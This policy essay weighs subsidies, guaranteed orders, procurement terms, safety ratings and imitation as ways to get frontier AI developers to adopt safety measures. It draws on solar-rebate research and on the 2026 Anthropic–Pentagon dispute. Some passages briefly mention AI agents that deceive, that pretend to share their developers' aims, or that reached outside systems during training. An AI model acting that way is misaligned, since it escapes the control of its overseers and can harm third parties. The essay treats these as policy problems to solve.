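In 2007, California began paying households a rebate for each watt of solar capacity they installed. The rate started at $2.50 and fell in steps. Each time the customers of one of the state's three big electricity companies had installed a set amount of capacity, the rebate dropped for that company's remaining customers. A household in one company's territory could therefore get more money than a similar household in another's.

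*Getting Green with Solar Subsidies* (Hughes and Podolefsky, 2015) used differences in rebates among three territories to isolate the rebates' effect on solar installations. Other things changed between 2007 and 2012, including a federal tax credit that became much more generous, but those changes reached all three territories together. If installations slowed in one territory after its rebate dropped, but not in the others, the lower rebate was the likely cause.

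Raising the rebate for household solar panels from $5,600 to $6,070 would increase installations by an estimated 10 per cent, and with no rebate there would have been an estimated 53 per cent fewer. About 99,000 households installed panels over the period, or roughly 45 a day, so an extra $470 per rebate would have brought in four or five more households a day.

The programme also paid the other 47 per cent of buyers, who would have installed panels anyway and received $121 million of the $440 million in rebates. The rebates caused nearly 53,000 installations, so the full $440 million works out at about $8,300 for each. Hughes and Podolefsky estimate the cost at $130 to $196 per tonne of carbon dioxide. A government can compare that figure with the cost of other ways to cut emissions, but AI risk has no equivalent unit for making such comparisons.

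If there are only five developers, the share adopting a safety measure cannot rise by ten percentage points, because each developer is a fifth of the total. Suppose, with invented figures, that two of the five would adopt a measure without help and that the other three would need $30 million, $150 million and $900 million a year. The table shows what happens if the government offers all five the same payment.

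| Yearly payment to each adopter | Developers that adopt | Total cost | Cost per extra adopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | – |
| $30 million | 3 | $90 million | $90 million |
| $150 million | 4 | $600 million | $300 million |
| $900 million | 5 | $4.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

A $100 million payment would achieve no more than a $30 million one. The last developer, which may well be the riskiest, costs far more than the others.

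With so few developers, the government could negotiate with each one separately. Paying the three reluctant developers exactly what they need would cost $1.08 billion instead of $4.5 billion. But the developer that needs $30 million has an incentive to ask for $150 million, and the two that need nothing may claim to need payment too. Households can't bargain for more in this way because no single household matters enough.

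California's solar rebate shrank as more customers installed panels, so the earliest buyers got the most. This design might work better on AI developers than on households. The first developer to adopt a safety measure is the most likely to lose customers to rivals, and a payment that starts high and falls with each new adopter would compensate it. The falling rate also creates a deadline, and Californian households hurried to install panels in the weeks before each cut.

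### Money now or money later

Flanders, the northern part of Belgium, paid households mainly after they had installed their panels. From 2006, a household could sell a certificate for each megawatt-hour it generated, at a government-guaranteed price. Early adopters got €450 per certificate for 20 years. By the end of 2012, new adopters got €90 per certificate for 10 years.

De Groote and Verboven (2018), in *Subsidies and Time Discounting in New Technology Adoption*, compared how purchases responded to changes in these future payments and to changes in the price of a solar system. Cutting the present value of the payments by €1,000 deterred far fewer buyers than raising the price by €1,000. The two changes would have had the same effect if households had valued future money as financial markets do, but households behaved as if the interest rate were 15 per cent, when the market rate was about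 3 per cent.

A 4-kilowatt system in Flanders generates about 3.4 megawatt-hours a year, so an early adopter could expect €1,530 a year from certificates. At 3 per cent interest, 20 years of these payments are worth about €22,800 on the day of installation; at 15 per cent, about €9,600. Electricity customers, who paid for the scheme through higher prices, were therefore spending about €22,800 to get the effect of a €9,600 subsidy. De Groote and Verboven estimate that paying upfront would have saved €1.9 billion, or 51 per cent of the cost. That is more than €700 for every household in Flanders, although only 8.3 per cent of households had panels by the end.

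De Groote and Verboven could estimate the interest rate that households implicitly apply to future payments only because they observed monthly purchases among 2.7 million households. The same method could not estimate the rate for five companies. A frontier developer also has a finance department, so it should be less short-sighted than a household.

But De Groote and Verboven offer another explanation besides short-sightedness, which is that households may have doubted that the government would keep paying for 20 years. Developers have the same reason for doubt, especially where a new administration can cancel its predecessor's programmes. They may also care little about money that arrives in five years if they expect the AI race to be over by then. So a government that pays developers should probably pay them when they adopt a safety measure, under a contract it can't easily cancel, and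 recover the money if they drop the measure.

### What installers learned from their rivals

Rebates can also lower costs for later buyers, because producers' costs tend to fall as they gain experience (Wright's law). Bradt's *Unconventional Industrial Policy in the US Residential Solar Industry* examines solar installers, using data on more than 50,000 Californian systems from 2008 to 2013. The installers' own costs fell by about two-thirds in those years. An additional installation by a firm reduced that firm's costs 25 per cent more than an additional installation by a rival did, but the vast majority of the savings came from rivals' experience.

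Both results can be true because each installer has so many rivals. If a firm does 1 per cent of all installations, and learns 25 per cent more from each of its own than from each of its rivals', only a little over 1 per cent of its learning comes from its own work. For one of five equal firms, the share would be about 24 per cent. So even among five AI developers, most of the learning could come from others, provided that it spreads as easily as it does among installers.

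What one company learns from running a safety filter probably doesn't spread to its rivals the way solar installers' experience does. An installer can hire a rival's workers or look at a rival's work from the street, but records of how a safety filter fails stay inside the company that runs it. A government could make publishing those records a condition of payment. Getting enough experience is less of a problem, since a filter on a popular chatbot processes more cases in a day than a solar installer handles in a lifetime.

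Bradt also simulated the industry without California's rebates and found only 4 per cent fewer installations, whereas Hughes and Podolefsky estimated 53 per cent fewer. They cite another study, by Burr, that estimated 85 per cent. Hughes and Podolefsky extrapolate from the rebate changes that households experienced, while Bradt's model lets installation firms enter, leave and change how much they sell. The estimated effect of a $470 change in the rebate is more reliable than any of the three estimates for abolishing it, because it stays close to changes that actually happened.

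Bradt also found that paying new installation firms to start up would have increased installations more than the rebates did. The equivalent in AI would be to fund new outside evaluators rather than the developers they test. More evaluators would shorten queues and lower fees, but they would still need developers to give them access.

### How a guaranteed order works

A rebate works only if people can already buy the product. If the product doesn't exist, or nobody makes it in quantity, a government can instead offer an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy it at a set price if someone develops it to a set standard.

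Pinsent (2024) summarises the best-known case in *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*. In the 2000s, pneumococcal diseases, which include a common form of pneumonia, killed hundreds of thousands of people a year in countries too poor to pay for new vaccines, so companies invested little in developing them. In 2007, a group of governments and philanthropists pledged $1.5 billion through Gavi, an organisation that pays for vaccination in poor countries.

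The donors promised to add to the price poor countries could afford, but only for vaccines that met their standard. Companies had to risk their own money on development and factories. By 2011, Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline had qualifying vaccines and contracts for large-scale production, and the donors began paying for doses. If every company had failed, the donors would have kept their money.

An invented example shows why a company would accept these terms. Suppose it must spend $400 million for a 70 per cent chance of a working vaccine, and poor countries can pay only what each dose costs to make. Without help, the company loses the $400 million even if the vaccine works. If donors promise an extra $7 on each of the first 100 million doses, a working vaccine would earn the company $700 million above production costs. Its expected return is 70 per cent of that, or $490 million, so the investment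 is worthwhile.

Pinsent reports that the commitment brought the vaccines forward by about five years and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. That estimate depends on a judgement about when companies would have supplied poor countries without the commitment, because there was no comparison group.

Frontier, a fund unrelated to frontier AI, has promised $925 million since 2022 for technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air. According to Pinsent, total spending on carbon removal before then was only $30 million. Pinsent expects carbon removal to need billions more before it becomes cheap enough for a mass market.

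Advance market commitments look promising for AI because they don't depend on many marginal adopters. A few rich buyers are enough, as long as several companies can compete for the order. But an AI safety measure does nothing until a developer puts it into its own system. The vaccine programme had patients who wanted the vaccine, and carbon removal has no users to persuade because it takes carbon out of the air whoever runs the machine.

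### Who would sell a safety measure to whom?

Frontier developers invent many of their own safety measures, and only they can apply such measures to their models. If a government promised to buy a better misuse filter, a developer would probably win the order and deliver the filter by running it on its own service. The government would in effect be paying a company to use its own product. Anthropic and OpenAI could have collected such a payment in 2025 for filters they were adopting anyway.

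The government could instead buy from an outside firm. Suppose a start-up builds a monitor that detects deception in AI agents, and the government buys a licence for all five developers. The start-up gets paid, but any developer can choose not to use the monitor. Grant-funded research already has this problem, but here it arises at a later stage, when more money has been spent.

A better arrangement would make the developers the buyers. Each of the five could promise to pay $20 million a year for a monitor, and to run it, if an independent panel found that it caught 90 per cent of planted deceptions with very few false alarms. Start-ups would then compete for $100 million a year. Because all five developers would sign at once, none would have to commit before the others. A government could contribute money to encourage them to sign. But a developer that fears delay more than expense would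 probably refuse, or press for a standard that is easy to meet.

Guaranteed orders seem best suited to outside evaluations, because the evaluator and the developer are separate organisations and the government itself wants the result. Steinhardt complained that the hard tests, such as those for deception over a long task, have few customers. A government could promise to buy 20 such evaluations at $3 million each, once a test gives the same answer when different teams run it. The promised $60 million would give evaluators a reason to build the tests now. Developers would still have to provide access but would not have to pay.

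All of these schemes need a standard set in advance. Clinical trials can show whether a vaccine protects people, but researchers don't yet agree on how to measure deception in an AI model. A badly written standard would oblige the government to buy a test that doesn't work. This may be why the idea of using these schemes for AI safety has not gone far. In June 2024, a commenter on Pinsent's summary mentioned a group that was considering a commitment for AI safety credits, but gave no details.

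### A discount for customers who choose certified models

There are few frontier developers, but they have millions of customers, and a subsidy could change what some of those customers buy, as it does for some solar buyers. In Tsoy's model, business customers underpay for safety because none wants to fund an improvement that also helps its rivals. A government could pay the difference.

Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Usage Credit" for businesses and individuals who subscribe to safety-certified AI services. In his example, a business choosing between two providers would get a 10 per cent tax credit on every token it bought from the certified one. Providers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text. The certificate would cover qualities that customers might not otherwise pay for, such as resistance to attacks, safeguards against misuse, and evidence that the model is not pretending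 to share its developer's aims.

Suppose developers A and B each sell $10 billion of AI services a year to American businesses, but only A has a safety certificate. If a credit for buying from certified developers persuades one in twenty of B's customers to switch, B loses about $500 million a year in sales. A $60 million safety measure that would earn B the certificate then looks cheap. The credit would work even if most customers ignored it, just as most households could ignore California's extra $470 solar rebate. This is the closest AI policy comes to a solar rebate, because many small decisions by customers together give a developer a strong reason to act.

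The rebate would be an expensive way to get both developers to adopt the safety measures. Before B responds, the Treasury pays 10 per cent of A's $10.5 billion in sales, or $1.05 billion a year. Once B also has a certificate and its customers return, the Treasury pays $2 billion a year, while the two developers' safety measures cost $120 million. Nearly all the customers would have bought AI services without the rebate, compared with about half the buyers of solar panels in California.

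A 10 per cent tax on uncertified services would create the same price gap and cost the public nothing once both developers qualified. Arbel prefers rewards because he sees little political support in the United States for mandates and penalties, and a new tax would meet the same resistance. A smaller credit would also save money. If a 2 per cent credit led one customer in a hundred to switch, B would still lose $100 million a year.

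The form of the payment matters too. Hughes and Podolefsky cite a study by Gallagher and Muehlegger, which found that waiving sales tax on hybrid cars had ten times the effect of an income tax credit, partly because buyers got the money at once and without paperwork. So the AI credit would probably work better as a discount on the monthly bill, though that would do nothing for people who use a free chatbot.

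Arbel expects the credit to influence foreign developers too, noting that Korean appliance makers, Japanese carmakers and Chinese solar manufacturers redesigned their products to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives. But those incentives relied on measurable standards, and he acknowledges that AI has no comprehensive set of criteria yet. He suggests starting with common-sense requirements and updating them once or twice a year. If the requirements are so easy that every developer already meets them, the credit gives none of them a price advantage and taxpayers subsidize everyone's AI purchases.

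### When the government is the customer

Governments buy AI services, and one government can spend as much as thousands of ordinary customers. Arbel suggests an "AI Safety Charter" that would give developers with a strong safety record priority in federal procurement, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research. He cites the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) as evidence that federal purchasing can influence even the leading developers.

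The dispute shows that influence, but the department was using it to remove limits on AI. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than its commercial terms. For example, they allowed offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system attacks people without human control.

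In autumn 2025, the Department of War told Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude's use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all developers selling to the department by ordering it to put the "any lawful use" condition into every contract for AI services.

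At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave the company three days to agree, or he would declare it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March, the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

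The lost contract would have brought Anthropic at most $100 million a year, less than 0.2 per cent of the annualised revenue that Reuters reported for July 2026. The ban on contractors was a much larger threat. Anthropic told the court that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

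These figures come from a litigant, and other evidence suggests the damage was limited. Anthropic's chief executive said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the designation left the vast majority of customers unaffected. A court injunction suspended most of the measures from 26 March. Some consumers moved towards the company, and LightSource reports that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store on 28 February, the day after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban. In November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul.

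The Pentagon persuaded Anthropic to give up most of its restrictions through negotiation, then failed to remove the last two with a threat worth billions. Anthropic said publicly that no amount of "intimidation or punishment" would change its position. A company that depended more on military contracts might well have given way. The Pentagon also didn't need Anthropic to give way, because it could buy elsewhere. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the time the talks with Anthropic collapsed.

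### What the courts made of it

The department's supporters argue that procurement should work this way. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute said in a statement from the institute that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but can't expect to be part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". A buyer also needs to know that a product will work when it is needed. The supporters have a serious argument about who should decide how a democracy uses weapons, but a policymaker could accept it and still notice that what the buyer wanted conflicted with the safety measure.

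Two courts disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the measures were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, although she noted that the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion 2–1 under a different statute. That statute covers anyone who might "manipulate" how a product works, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the motive.

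This reasoning could affect safety measures that have nothing to do with warfare, because developers commonly build such measures into a model through training. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially designated a national security threat (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The decision may not stand. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse 2026) predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

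### Which safety conditions a buyer will insist on

An earlier episode suggests that civilian agencies, like the military, can find safety measures inconvenient. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to allow those requests. The agency had legitimate reasons for its questions, but as a customer it wanted fewer refusals.

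Government buyers do insist on safety when a lack of it would harm them. The department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance, and it tests each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. A purchaser has good reason to demand a model that doesn't leak secrets or fail under attack, but less reason to pay to protect people who will never use its systems, as in the earlier example of a travel agency and a pathogen.

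Congress could correct for this by writing safety conditions into federal purchasing law, so that no agency could waive them to get a product with fewer restrictions. For example, it could bar agencies from buying any model that an outside evaluator had not tested before release. A preference like Arbel's, which depends on officials' goodwill, is easier to reverse and may be worth little to a developer that has watched the past year's events. Trade associations told the California court that their members now fear similar treatment without any findings or process. The same kind of mistrust may have led Flemish households to discount their government's promises.

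Developers also have bargaining power. After the ban, agencies kept discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and the order cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. A government that wants a particular frontier capability may have only one supplier, which limits its power to impose safety conditions or remove them.

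### Risks that arise before anyone buys

Buyers have no say while a developer trains and tests a model. Several incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 began at that stage, when AI agents got into outside computer systems they were supposed to leave alone. Customers could not have prevented these incidents by choosing between finished products.

Arbel's certificate would not have helped much either, because it mostly describes the model's properties. A government could extend the certificate to the developer's conduct, including how it isolates agents during training and who can stop a test that goes wrong. Customers would not need to understand this, since they would only see a lower price. In the earlier example, B would then lose $500 million a year for having badly secured test systems.

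But a certifier would need continuing access to the most secret part of a developer's business, and a certificate issued last spring would be weak evidence about a model in training today. The financial penalty would also come after the incident. A developer that kept its most capable model for its own research would have no sales of that model to lose.

Guaranteed orders might help more at this stage. Outside security companies could build secure environments for testing AI agents, and all the developers could use them. Developers already have reason to want these environments, because an escaped agent can bring investigations and delay the next model. An order from a government or from the developers together could solve the problem if the main obstacle is that good containment doesn't exist yet, or takes too long for each company to build alone. But if developers avoid containment because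 it slows training and rivals don't bother with it, they might leave even an excellent test environment unused.

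## Imitation, ratings and reputation

People copy one another and companies care about their reputations, so a government might be able to spread safety measures without paying for them. Imitation helped solar power spread. Bollinger and Gillingham (2012), in *Peer Effects in the Diffusion of Solar Photovoltaic Panels*, found that in California one more installation in a zip code raised the chance of another there by 0.78 percentage points. That is the chance that anyone in an average-sized zip code installs panels, so the effect on a single family is tiny. But if the effects simply add up, thirteen more installations would raise the chance by about 10 percentage points.

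### Copying a neighbour, or sharing a street

Neighbours may install solar panels at about the same time without influencing each other. They often have similar incomes and roofs, or an installer may have advertised on their street.

Rode and Müller (2021), in *I spot, I adopt!*, tried to separate imitation from such shared circumstances. They matched about 71,000 solar systems installed by the end of 2010 to individual buildings, using data on almost three million buildings in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. They compared each building with itself in other years, and with buildings on the same stretch of street in the same year. This removed the effect of anything that reached the whole street at once, such as a new subsidy.

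Some causes could still affect only some neighbours, so Rode and Müller also used the slope and direction of the nearby roofs that already had panels. A roof that faces the sun gives its owner a reason to install panels but gives the family next door none. If that family still becomes more likely to install them, it is probably copying.

After these corrections, nearby panels in general had no causal effect on whether a household installed its own. Only panels visible from the household's own building had an effect, and they raised the probability of installing about eight times as much as hidden ones.

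Bollinger, Gillingham and colleagues (2019), in *Visibility and Peer Influence in Durable Good Adoption*, reached a similar result by a different method. Whether passers-by can see a neighbour's panels depends largely on the roof's direction and nearby trees. Panels visible from the road encouraged adoption on the same street up to at least 500 metres away, whereas hidden panels had an effect only within 100 metres. Word of mouth could explain the effect of the hidden panels, but so could some very local circumstance that the neighbours shared.

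A government could test imitation more directly with a field experiment, choosing towns at random for a campaign in which residents with solar panels talk to their neighbours, then comparing installations there with those in other towns. There are too few frontier AI developers for such an experiment.

### Twelve safety frameworks

If visibility matters as much to AI developers as to households, developers are likely to copy each other's published documents more readily than each other's internal precautions. The best test is the safety framework, which developers publish.

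Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, after working on it with METR. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a government summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed ones. Four more companies signed later. The March and December 2025 editions of METR's report both counted twelve published frameworks, as did *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an article by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, updated in March 2026.

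All twelve companies had signed the Seoul commitments. The other eight signatories had not published the frameworks they promised, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They include the French developer Mistral and all three Chinese signatories.

At most two of the twelve companies, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, could have copied Anthropic without being prompted by the summit. The other nine published within ten months of it, and no other company published for a year after that. In Mansfield's model of imitation, the eight that still had not published should have felt the most pressure to follow. The pattern looks more like a promise that some companies kept and others didn't. But the summit may deserve less credit than the dates suggest, since companies that already planned to publish had little to lose by signing.

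Imitation is clearer in the frameworks' content. Williams and Freund report that many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's, but they copied the less demanding parts more often. METR found that all twelve frameworks described safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine set out conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Cohere's had neither. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve and found that a company adopting every leading practice already in use among its peers would get 54 per cent. That is three times the median score, so most developers could improve a great deal by copying one another.

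Laws cannot explain the original twelve frameworks, because California's requirement to publish one took effect only in January 2026. They probably explain some of the later revisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates companies' safety practices, notes that five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Companies also influenced governments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the voluntary frameworks as a source for the rules in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic's example may have had more effect on legislators than on the companies that never published a framework.

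### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Companies can also copy a competitor that weakens its safety commitments. Anthropic's policy originally implied that it would stop developing and releasing more capable models if it could not keep their risks acceptably low. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests had not shown clearly when a model became dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers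 was "currently not possible".

The company also argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers would take the lead. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The developer in the earlier payoff table has the same reason not to act alone, since it loses $50 million if it is the only one to adopt. Williams and Freund report another argument, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a costly pause.

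Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including the filters against chemical and biological weapons, and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. It moved stronger protection against theft by foreign states into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

The old pledge was weaker than many people thought because, as Williams and Freund point out, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic broadened this exception in the policy's second version. The company now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals do so first or if it gains a clear lead.

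Much of the criticism concerned trust. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to think the policy bound Anthropic, although the company had always been able to change it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, though he preferred that it do so openly rather than silently. METR's policy director feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk grows gradually and no clear threshold forces anyone to stop.

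Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but came to a more favourable view. They had never thought an actual pause likely, and they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that a company won't keep. Whether they are right depends on what the old pledge was achieving. If Anthropic would never have paused, little was lost by dropping the pledge except a false sense of security. But a pledge to pause can change a company's behaviour even if the company never pauses, and Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to develop better misuse filters.

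Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. By July, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) presents the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

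The findings do not establish that the other three copied Anthropic. The reviewers objected that OpenAI's updated framework lets it adjust its requirements according to what competitors do. METR had already listed a second version of that framework in December 2025, and if the reviewers meant this version, OpenAI moved first. All four companies also faced the same race and the same political climate, which could explain why they made similar changes. At most, the evidence shows that none of the four now promises to stop alone.

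### What a public grade can change

Fuel-economy labels are a natural model for rating AI companies, and they work partly because buyers can use them to see how much money they would save. If a driver covers 12,000 miles a year and petrol costs $3.50 a gallon, a car that does 40 miles to the gallon uses 300 gallons a year, 100 fewer than one that does 30, and saves $350. Refrigerator labels let buyers make the same comparison for electricity. Both kinds of label rely on repeatable tests.

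A safety grade for an AI company mostly concerns harm to people other than its customers. Car buyers have not always paid even for their own safety. Arbel recounts that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive edge from its safety campaign, although Volvo later built a strong reputation on safety.

The best-known scorecard for AI companies comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, and seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. A company's overall score is the average of its six grades, where an A counts as 4.0 and an F as 0. The table shows each company's overall score alongside its score in the Summer 2025 edition.

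| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |

Two companies new to the table, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, scored 0.87 and 0.33. Anthropic's C+ was the highest grade.

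Anthropic's overall score hardly moved in the year it dropped its best-known promise, partly because the score is an average. Its framework still earned the highest grade in that area, a B−, and even if the reviewers had marked it down by a whole letter, the overall score would have fallen by only about 0.17. A customer who looked only at the overall grade would not have noticed the change.

Unlike fuel economy figures, the grades also depend on judgement. Reviewers decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and they have to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. Two of the headings are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Some of the score therefore reflects cooperation with the institute and agreement with its aims.

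There is little evidence that the ratings have changed any developer's conduct. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the winter and summer editions after publishing a more detailed framework, but the approaching legal deadlines explain its publication at least as well as the ratings do. The survey has revealed some details of whistleblowing policies that companies had not published. But reviewers complained in 2026, as they had in earlier editions, that companies rarely set numerical thresholds. xAI, whose grade fell to an F, failed to return the survey for the first time since the index began.

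Ratings can discourage openness. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it reported that testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The reviewers had good reason to object, but they had less to criticize in a rival that disclosed nothing. A rating would avoid this problem if it gave nondisclosure the lowest possible score. It would also be easier to compare across companies if it scored specific facts, such as how many days outside evaluators had with a model before employees began using it widely.

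### Medals and a leaderboard

Arbel thinks prestige can motivate companies where money does not. His model is the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, which the United States created in 1987 to encourage better goods and services. It carries no cash prize, yet an analysis for the government's standards institute estimated benefits of about 820 times the cost, mostly from improvements that companies made while pursuing it. He also cites a federal programme that awards a flag to workplaces with good safety standards. Injury rates at these workplaces are about half the industry average.

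Arbel proposes a "Presidential Frontier AI Safety Medal", which the White House would award to perhaps three organisations a year on condition that they publish some of their safety practices or tools. An independent body would also run a public leaderboard showing which organisations had solved recognised safety problems first. He expects prestige in safety to help companies recruit.

The workplace programme's injury figures have the same weakness as a simple count of solar panels on a street. Safe workplaces are more likely to apply for the flag, so much of the difference in injuries may have existed before they joined. The Baldrige award could draw on thousands of companies, and most of the benefit came from the effort they made to compete, whether or not they won. If only the five large developers competed for three AI medals a year, most of them would win one every year. A medal would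 be worth more if at most one were awarded each year, and none when nobody deserved it.

Arbel argues that nobody can reliably fake the achievement needed to top a leaderboard. But more capable models often score higher on safety tests, so the company with the most capable model could top the ranking without doing any extra safety work. Rewarding whoever solves a problem first also gives the other four developers no credit for using the solution. A leaderboard meant to encourage adoption would show which developers had put each proven measure into use and how long they took.

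A further problem with a presidential medal is that the White House, which would award it, also ordered federal agencies to stop using the products of Anthropic, the company with the highest safety grade. Researchers might respect a prize more if a scientific academy chose the winners.

### When one example is a fifth of the field

One more solar installation changes solar adoption in a Californian zip code by less than a percentage point. Each of the five large AI developers has only four peers, all of which read its published policies, so a single developer's decision could change what the whole group does.

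Suppose five developers have different conditions for keeping a safety pledge. A keeps it whatever the others do, B if at least one other developer does, C if at least two do, D if at least three do, and E only if all the others do. If A makes the pledge, B joins, then C, D and E. If A later drops it, E leaves, which makes D leave, then C, then B. A's decision therefore determines whether all five keep the pledge or none do.

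Anthropic came closest to being developer A, at least for those who believed its pledge was binding. Its new policy explicitly makes the stronger safeguards depend on what others do. If every developer takes that position, each may wait for another to move first. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

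Safety pledges are also much easier to abandon than solar panels. A household that has paid for panels will normally leave them on the roof, where neighbours continue to see them. Anthropic published four further versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) between February and 8 July. A government that hopes developers will copy a good example should therefore ask the company setting it for a commitment that is hard to withdraw, such as a multi-year contract with an outside evaluator that covers future models.

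## Legal requirements aimed at a few firms

Anthropic could withdraw its pledge to pause because no law required a pause. A legal requirement is harder to abandon, and it also applies to developers that no affordable subsidy would persuade. In the earlier example of two developers, an expected penalty of $55 million a year for declining a safety measure leads both to adopt it. The public pays only for checking compliance, and that cost depends heavily on the number of firms.

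### 146 refineries or 247 million vehicles

A litre of petrol releases the same amount of carbon wherever it is burned, so a government could tax that carbon when the petrol leaves the refinery instead of measuring the exhaust from every vehicle. Metcalf and Weisbach (2009), in *The Design of a Carbon Tax*, counted 146 refineries and 247 million registered vehicles in the United States.

Drivers pay much the same whether the government collects a fuel tax from refiners or at the pump, because refiners add the tax to the price. The government can therefore collect the tax wherever it is easiest. For coal, Metcalf and Weisbach chose to collect it at the country's 1,438 mines. For natural gas, Senator Whitehouse's *Carbon Pollution Fees* says that collecting it at the well may be impractical because there are over 500,000 wells. But a few companies run most of the wells, and the 500 largest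 operators produce more than 93 per cent of the gas.

Refineries, mines and large gas operators add up to 2,084 taxpayers. Adding the places where fuel enters the country, Metcalf and Weisbach conclude that fewer than 3,000 collection points would cover about 80 per cent of American greenhouse gas emissions. The Alliance for Market Solutions' later *Pro Growth Carbon Tax* (2019) estimates about 2,300 collection points for 80 per cent and 6,000 for close to 90 per cent. On those figures, each percentage point of emissions takes an average of about 29 collection points up to 80 per cent coverage and about 370 after that.

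A frontier developer is like a refinery in that what it builds into a model reaches every customer. If monitoring one company closely took 20 inspectors (an invented figure), monitoring five developers would take 100, while monitoring 10,000 of their business customers would take 200,000.

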